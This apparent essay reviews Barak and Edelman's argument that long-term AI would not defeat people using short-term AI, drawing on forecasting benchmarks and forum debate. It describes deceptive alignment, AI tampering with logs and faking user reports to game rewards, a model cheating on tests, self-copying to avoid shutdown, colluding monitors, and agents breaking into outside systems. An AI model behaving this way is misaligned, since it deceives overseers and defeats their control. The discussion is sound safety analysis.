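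That result is only one pair of numbers, so we can't tell from it whether skill adds a fixed 240 days, as the doubling formula would suggest, or multiplies the range by five. If an ordinary forecaster can predict events two years ahead, a superforecaster could predict them two years and eight months ahead in the first case and ten years ahead in the second.

### AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems have now roughly caught up with superforecasters on standard questions, such as whether a law will pass by a certain date. The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In July 2026, the institute's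 *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were about level with superforecasters on its benchmark, though not clearly ahead.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores all come from one round in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The company has an interest in the answer, but its objection is fair, and the institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

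Another problem, which Dominus (2026) raises in *The Copier Line*, is that some ForecastBench questions give forecasters the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. None of the 527 forecasters tested reliably beat that price. If an AI system does well on those questions, much of its score may therefore reflect the bettors' forecasts.

In September 2026, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament. In the second quarter of 2025, professional forecasters still had a clear lead over bots, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies involved, describes results like the Cup's as closer to exhibition matches than strict contests. He thinks AI's main advantage is the amount of research it can do, since a language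 model can do in half an hour what would take him a week.

None of these results compares short forecasts with long ones in a way that would test Claim 1. The Metaculus Cup questions resolved within months. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls it an open question whether skill on clearly defined questions extends to distant, loosely defined ones.

Past forecasts by people offer little basis for comparison either. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that many were too vague to score. Researchers could test an AI system on past events instead, but its training data may already contain the answers. A fair test of 25-year forecasts would need a model trained only on text from before 2001.

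Long-range planners also have to predict what would happen if they acted differently, and AI systems have been weaker at that. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The institute's researchers thought AI had probably improved since then but still trailed superforecasters.

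### The Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman's evidence from human careers comes from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues of Swedish men who had taken the army's entrance tests. The average score on these tests is 5. The table shows most of the occupations that Barak and Edelman list.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Yearly earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640,000 |
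| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675,000 |

Barak and Edelman class the executives and politicians as long-range decision-makers. These men score lower than the doctors but earn more. They argue that if fast, accurate thinking were the key to leading a company or country, leaders would come from the top 0.1% on tests of it, about three standard deviations above average. They admit that companies might do better with cleverer executives, but think this unlikely given how much companies already pay.

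One weakness of this argument is that leaders need many qualities. Suppose companies chose executives from the top 0.1% of people on the total of 16 unrelated, equally important qualities. The average executive would be only 0.84 standard deviations above average on each quality, almost exactly the figure for heads of large Swedish companies. The Swedish executives' modest scores therefore show that test ability isn't the main thing companies select for, but it could still matter as much as any other quality. Medical schools, by contrast, select heavily on academic results, which would raise doctors' scores regardless of how far ahead doctors have to plan.

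The scores also rise with company size, from 5.8 to 6.7. If larger companies require longer-range planning, that trend counts against Claim 1.

The human range is also narrow. Doctors and heads of large companies differ by about a third of a standard deviation on a test. A machine might read every contract, complaint and market report a company has ever received, and we can't estimate how much that would help by comparing people whose test scores differ slightly.

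Pay is a poor measure of planning skill because it also depends on bargaining power, responsibility and how much money a decision affects. If a company makes a billion kronor in profit, a chief executive who raises that by 1% adds 10 million, about five times the average pay of the heads of large companies. High pay is therefore compatible with skill making only a small difference to long-range decisions. But a small advantage in running large companies would then be worth a lot to an AI system too.

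Altogether, the Swedish figures do little to support Claim 1. The evidence from weather and border changes is much stronger.

### Planning without a long forecast

Even if Barak and Edelman are right about prediction, a planner may not need to predict very far ahead, because it can watch what happens and revise its plan.

Suppose a shop sold 100 units of a product in December. Each month, sales are equally likely to rise or fall by 10 units from the month before. The shopkeeper loses money on each unit she orders too many or too few. An ordinary shopkeeper can't foresee any changes, while a more skilled one knows the next month's sales but nothing beyond that. The table shows how many units each gets wrong over a year, on average.

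| | Ordinary shopkeeper | Shopkeeper who foresees one month |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the whole year's stock at the start | 235 | 208 |
| Orders each month | 120 | 0 |

Suppose that, of two shopkeepers, only the more skilled one can predict sales a month ahead. If both have to fix the year's orders in advance, that foresight removes only about a tenth of the errors. It removes all of them if both can order every month, even though neither shopkeeper can predict December's sales in January.

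Replanning also works against chaos. An error of 1 that doubles every two days grows to 1,024 in 20 days. If a planner measures the error every two days and brings it back to 1, it never exceeds 2. The planner needs to predict only two days ahead, but it must be able to make large enough corrections.

A planner can also pay to keep its options open. The shopkeeper could accept a higher unit price from a supplier who lets her order monthly. Or she could make the future easier to predict by selling subscriptions, which commit customers to buying a fixed amount. Large companies do this with long contracts, and governments with treaties.

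Small advantages can also accumulate without any long forecast. A company that grows by 7% a year because it makes slightly better decisions each month will be 1.8 times as large after 30 years as one that started at the same size and grew by 5%. One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay added that an AI system would need to find only one long-range plan that worked.

This reply seems right about many business decisions, where results arrive within weeks and mistakes are easy to fix. It is weaker when a decision can't be undone. A forester who plants the wrong trees may be stuck with them for forty years, and a government may get only one chance to respond to an ultimatum. In those cases the planner needs a good long-range forecast or a lot of luck.

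Wang and colleagues found in a study of failed runs that current agents often fail to correct themselves when they have the chance. Better short-range foresight helps a machine little over a year if it doesn't detect when its plan has gone wrong. People can replan too, and a shopkeeper who gets next month's forecast from an AI system can place the same orders as a machine that runs the whole shop.

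## Would AI with long-term plans defeat people who use short-term AI?

Barak and Edelman wrote their essay in response to the fear that an AI system with its own goals will escape human control and destroy much or all of humanity. People usually imagine this as a battle that machines win because they are more capable. Barak and Edelman object that people will have powerful AI on their side by then, so a long-term AI would have to defeat people who use short-term AI. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI.

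### The argument step by step

1. People can lose control to an AI system only if there is a powerful AI with long-term goals (Hypothesis 1).
2. People will also have powerful short-term AI, unless only AI with long-term goals can be powerful in several key domains (Hypothesis 2). So people lose control only if Hypothesis 2 is true as well.
3. Greater intelligence brings a smaller advantage in long-range planning than in work that others can judge at once (Claim 1).
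4. Developers can build powerful short-term AI, either by training it on short-term objectives (Claim 5) or by taking useful parts out of a long-term system (Claim 2).
5. AI trained on short-term objectives won't reliably develop long-term goals, unless those goals are connected to what the training rewards (Claim 6).
6. Hypothesis 2 is therefore doubtful, and a long-term AI would probably be one competitor among many.

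"Powerful" here means far better than all people today in many fields. An agent has a goal if the simplest explanation of everything it did is that it was trying to achieve that goal. Maximising next week's return on shares is a short-term goal, while maximising a company's value over the next decade is a long-term one. Barak and Edelman accept Hypothesis 1 for the sake of argument and criticise Hypothesis 2.

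The second step has a gap. Barak and Edelman take Hypothesis 2 to mean that long-term AI would completely dominate other AI. A commenter on their essay on the LessWrong forum suggested that long-term AI might be only slightly more powerful, with an advantage equivalent to about 50% more computing power. Almost everyone might still choose it, as firms often choose a tool that is only a little better than its rival. Powerful short-term AI would then be possible, making Hypothesis 2 false, but few people would be using it when they needed it.

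### An adviser or a chief executive

Barak and Edelman describe two ways a company could use AI to make strategic decisions. In one, an AI adviser simulates the effects of possible decisions and may recommend one, but people decide. The adviser has to explain how its advice would improve something they can measure. For example, it might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the managers could check after a few months whether the share had grown.

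An AI chief executive would choose an entire strategy. Its individual steps would not have to improve any measure, and there might be no short explanation of why it was good. The company would benefit only if it followed the strategy to the end, so it would have to trust the AI blindly. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games, and they doubt that boards would accept them. They can't rule out an AI with superhuman gut feeling, but they see no sign of one in the successes of deep learning.

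In the discussion, Barak described in more detail a software company that uses AI. Its leaders might want to maximise profit ten years ahead, but they would still set short-term goals such as faster web pages or more clicks on advertisements. Separate AI systems would propose features, write the code and test it, each with its own objective. The system testing the code would be rewarded for finding bugs, and the one writing it would be rewarded for avoiding them.

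One commenter thought that this arrangement would leave the human chief executive with nothing to do. The commenter estimated that Jeff Bezos could read about 1,000 pages of reports a day, while an AI running Amazon could read about 30 billion. The commenter could not believe that a central decision-maker would gain nothing from reading even 100 times as much as a person. If the short-term systems did all the analysis instead, and their conclusions determined the strategy, the company would have built a long-term AI out of short-term parts.

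The second possibility is a serious problem for the essay. A chief executive who approves every recommendation adds little, and one who overrules good advice costs the company money, so competition may gradually reduce the role to a formality. But the adviser has to predict a measurable result each time, so people have regular chances to find out if its advice is bad. They wouldn't have those chances with a chief executive who asks them to wait ten years.

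Barak expects human leaders to keep their positions because people trust them. He argues that people choose presidents largely because they believe those leaders share their interests, so an AI would have to be far better before anyone put it in charge. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that an AI could pose as a person or hire one as a front. She expected many people to volunteer if the job brought wealth and status.

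### Where long-term goals could come from

Claim 2 is that people may be able to extract short-term parts from a long-term system and use them safely. Barak and Edelman point to early work on finding useful components inside neural networks, and to ideas from AlphaZero that improved Stockfish. They add that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. For example, undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, which took physicists several scientific revolutions to discover. A complex system could likewise explain its reasoning to a simpler one that checks it.

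Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, replied that nobody knows how to extract such parts, even in principle. He didn't consider Stockfish a successful example. It can't be one by the essay's own definitions, because winning a chess game counts as a short-term goal for AlphaZero too. Edelman agreed that extraction would probably be extremely hard. Barak thought it might be unnecessary, since developers would start with systems trained on short-term goals and only have to stop them from developing long-term ones.

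Claim 6 is about whether training on short-term objectives could accidentally produce long-term goals. Barak and Edelman imagine an AI programmer that earns a reward when its code passes a test. After training, it also writes the tests for its own future work. It could deliberately write a faulty test, accept one low score and then collect easy rewards for years. They think it wouldn't, because training rewarded each task separately and never rewarded sacrificing one task's score to raise later ones.

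Their second example involves GPT-3, an early language model trained to predict the next token in a text. A model that wrote only the word "blah" would make its own text very easy to predict. Suppose a typical word adds 3 penalty points to a model's score, each of the first ten "blah"s adds 10, and each later one adds 0.01. Over 1,000 words, normal writing would total 3,000 points and "blah" about 110. GPT-3 didn't exploit this because its training scored each prediction separately, on text that people had written.

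These examples show that a system needn't maximise its total future reward, but it may still have long-term goals. Kosoy pointed out that evolution selected people for having descendants but gave them many preferences that have nothing to do with reproduction. A user can also assign a distant goal, as researchers do when they tell an agent to run a simulated company for 500 days.

Another commenter described a system with only short-term goals that would still behave like a long-term planner. It writes the best plan it can for a company's long-term profit, carries out the first step, and then writes a new plan. Developers could train it to imitate plans by human experts, without waiting years for results. Edelman, posting as benedelman, called this an interesting middle ground because the reward depends on predicted long-term results instead of actual ones, but he thought it was closer to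 a long-term agent. If he is right, short-term training can produce long-term AI quite directly.

Christiano also described a less direct route, called deceptive alignment. A system might happen to acquire a long-term goal during training and understand that training will change it if it scores badly. It would then have a reason to score well whatever its goal, so a good score wouldn't show developers what that goal is. Christiano estimated about a 25% chance that this would become a serious problem soon enough to matter and would resist simple fixes.

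Edelman found the idea plausible but speculative. He argued that a system that wants a high score can learn how to get one over many attempts, while a system with a different goal has to work out each time why scoring well would help. He also pointed out that deceptive alignment would refute the essay only if it happened extremely consistently, since otherwise people could use the systems without long-term goals. Christiano agreed that people would be much safer if deceptive alignment were inconsistent, but warned that developers might not be able to tell which systems had long-term goals.

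### How corrections could lengthen the horizon

Christiano's most detailed reply begins with a company that wants an AI to write good code and has no desire for one that plans ahead.

1. The company could judge the code by reading it and asking the AI to explain it. Running the code and seeing what users report in the first hour usually gives a better test, so the company trains the AI on those results.
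2. The AI learns to write good code, but it also learns to get good scores for bad code by altering logs, faking user reports or manipulating users.
3. Weeks later, the company discovers some of this tampering, perhaps because customers haven't come back.
4. The company labels those cases as bad behaviour and trains the AI on them. The AI's score now depends on what people find out weeks later.
5. The AI may learn not to tamper. But it may instead learn to tamper only in ways that nobody will discover within those weeks, in which case it now cares about results weeks ahead.
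6. If the company keeps correcting mistakes this way, each time over a longer period, the remaining failures may be ones it can't correct, because AI systems have already taken control.

Christiano assumes the AI needs only human-level long-range planning, because it can use its superior short-range skills to hide what it has done. This outcome could therefore happen even if Claim 1 is entirely true.

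The result depends on which systems exist before the correction. In the table's illustrative example, 20 of 100 systems never tamper, 75 tamper for a quick reward, and 5 tamper only when nobody will ever find out. Each correction removes 90% of the systems that tamper for a quick reward and none of the others.

| | At the start | After one correction | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never tamper | 20% | 62% | 78% |
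| Tamper for a quick reward | 75% | 23% | 3% |
| Tamper only when safe from discovery | 5% | 15% | 19% |

The corrections remove nearly all the visible tampering, but for every four honest systems there is still one that hides its tampering well. Christiano's example has no honest systems. At the start, 95% of the systems have short-term goals, 5% have long-term goals, and all of them tamper. With the same rate of removal, the long-term systems would make up 84% after two corrections. The outcome therefore depends mostly on how often training produces honest systems in the first place, which corrections based on discovered failures can't measure.

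In 2022, Christiano's "wild guess" was a 40% chance of a significant problem with tampering if developers kept using similar methods. The second step has since happened on a small scale. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in METR's tests that its measured time horizon was unreliable. Nobody has shown that developers' corrections then produced systems that care about whether they are caught weeks or months later.

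Edelman's main objection was that companies would have to ignore the danger. He expected that some tampering would be discovered and hurt the companies responsible, which would then take expensive precautions, as they do against dishonest employees. Another commenter compared the problem to climate change, to which governments and businesses have responded slowly despite decades of evidence. Edelman replied that pollution mostly harms people other than the polluter, while much of the harm from a dishonest AI falls on the company that has it. But if the AI stops visibly misbehaving after some extra training, the company has little financial reason to investigate further, however much harm everyone else suffers later.

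Barak proposed not training systems on the results of their work after release, so that they would have no stake in what happened to the code. That would block Christiano's fourth step. It would also mean giving up some of the best evidence of what works, which a company with eager competitors might not want to do.

### Winning without a long plan

Several commenters argued that an AI with no advantage in long-range planning could avoid such planning. One imagined an AI that used its superior engineering skills to break into computers and spread copies of itself, so that people could no longer switch it off. Another suggested that an AI unable to predict the future would gather money and influence, which help with almost any goal, and could decide later what to do with them.

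Small advantages can also add up. A trader with a 51% chance of winning each even bet has a 58% chance of being ahead after 101 bets and 98% after 10,001. Another commenter noted that someone who can predict the weather one day further ahead than an enemy may win a battle, and that a slight advantage in prediction can earn a fortune for someone who can bet heavily on it.

These advantages matter only if the other side lacks them. If people's short-term AI also predicts the weather one day further ahead, neither army gains an edge. Edelman asked why an AI that plans no better than people would be more likely to take over the world than ambitious people with short-term AI. The commenter who had suggested gathering money and influence conceded that such people plausibly could take over. Edelman thought that coordination and mutual deterrence might work against both threats.

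That defence requires short-term AI that people can direct and trust. Kosoy doubted that they could always direct it, because some goals are hard to specify. Her example was defending a computer system against an AI attacker. Barak replied that security experts already catalogue and score vulnerabilities, and that anyone can check whether an attack works by running it. Kosoy admitted that hacking was a poor example but maintained that a full specification would often take colossal effort. She asked how anyone would verify that a defence in biological security was foolproof.

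Christiano worried that if the AI systems people use for defence have long-term goals of their own, they might join the other side. People would then face AI without any AI they could rely on, which is the situation Barak and Edelman wanted to rule out.

One reader objected that an AI needs only one successful long-range plan, and more opportunities do make a success more likely. If each of 100 independent opportunities has a 1% chance of working, at least one will work 63% of the time. But if each attempt also has a 10% chance of being discovered and getting the system shut down, the system succeeds only 9% of the time, even with unlimited attempts. If the chance of discovery is also 1%, it succeeds half the time. The objection therefore depends heavily on whether people notice failed attempts and act on them.

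### What has changed since 2022

The essay said reinforcement learning had had "very limited success" outside games and other simple settings. That is out of date, because developers now use it to train language models on agentic tasks with many steps. Long tasks are still expensive to train on, as Claim 4 predicted, but developers have worked around much of the problem. Claim 5 has held up better, because models still learn first by predicting the next token, and most rewards in later training arrive within hours or days, not years.

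In the 2022 discussion, a commenter asked whether Barak was predicting that AI systems in, say, 2026 couldn't work mostly on their own for long periods. Barak answered that such systems would be made of parts whose short-term progress people can understand. For example, a self-driving car would get from New York to Los Angeles by completing many short drives. Its developers wouldn't train it by repeatedly sending it out and rewarding it only when it reached Los Angeles.

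Long projects in 2026 look rather like this. The agents that translated Bun worked on single files, with compiler errors and tests to guide them. But the commenter also predicted that developers would do some training on the results of whole tasks, and they now do. Christiano took a middle view in 2022. He expected a little of this training to make systems better at ordinary, understandable steps, and a lot to produce new and more worrying behaviour.

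Barak now works on alignment at OpenAI while remaining a professor at Harvard. He has recently put less weight on limits to AI planning and more on people's ability to notice failures in time. In September 2025 he wrote *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, about a book co-written by Eliezer Yudkowsky. The book argues that developers can't safely test an AI under the conditions that matter, because a failure then would kill everyone. The discussion of Barak's post compares this to testing a possible dictator by letting him pretend to rule a town. Good behaviour there wouldn't show what he would do with an army.

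Barak replied that there would be many generations of AI, each with more responsibility than the last. He expected their tasks to grow from minutes to months, and some to manage teams of other AI systems. He found it very unlikely that all of them would hide bad intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. People would see increasingly large failures, although they might explain them away. He also accepted that AI could eventually become so embedded in the world's infrastructure that humans might go extinct if every system turned malicious at once. This is a larger concession than it may seem, because the systems would not need an advantage in long-range planning to do that damage.

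In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Barak says AI abilities are still growing exponentially, perhaps faster now that AI helps to develop AI. He thinks the most important good news is that models haven't shown very significant scheming or collusion, so developers can use models to monitor other models. In his view, human supervision alone is arguably no longer enough to keep AI safe. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by contrast, says people can still understand what current models do by reviewing it directly. Both could be right if people can check any single piece of work but not all of it. Either way, Barak's defence now depends on AI monitors not colluding with the models they watch.

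In 2022, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover at 10% to 20% and shared the essay's doubts about an AI outwitting humanity with an elaborate plan. He has since become more worried, though not because he expects such a plan. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warns of a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term." He expects the danger to come from AI that fully automates AI research, which he thinks could take from several months to several years.

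In *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, Raj reports Christiano's view that reinforcement learning could reward agents for undermining human control, seeking power and hiding what they do. Raj also describes recent incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside computer systems without the researchers' knowledge. These incidents support Christiano's view that such behaviour is more than a theory, and Barak's view that failures will become visible before a catastrophe. They don't show whether developers will correct the underlying problem or only the behaviour they can see.

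### Three claims in one debate

Some of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that AI will plan for the long term, that it will do so better than people, and that its advantage will be decisive.

The evidence for the first claim is good if people provide the goal. Agents already run simulated businesses for a year, though their decisions mostly pay off within days or weeks. There is much less evidence that AI systems develop distant goals of their own. Barak's report of no very significant scheming is only weak evidence that they don't, because a system that hid such goals well would leave a similar record.

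The second claim is harder to judge. The business simulations lack a fair comparison with people, and AI forecasters have matched the best human ones only on questions that resolve fairly soon. Edelman said in 2022 that good evidence on how intelligence affects long-range planning was very hard to find, and that this was a major source of his uncertainty.

The third claim doesn't follow from the second. An AI could be the better planner and still lose to people who have more resources, or whose own AI compensates for their weaker planning. It could also win without planning any better than people, if they had given it control of their computers. Simulations could test part of this. In Vending-Bench Arena, AI agents already run vending machines that compete for the same customers, and a person with an AI adviser could run one of the machines. That would be a small version of Barak and Edelman's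 contest between two firms, though a simulated year of vending machine sales would reveal little about a struggle for control of a country.
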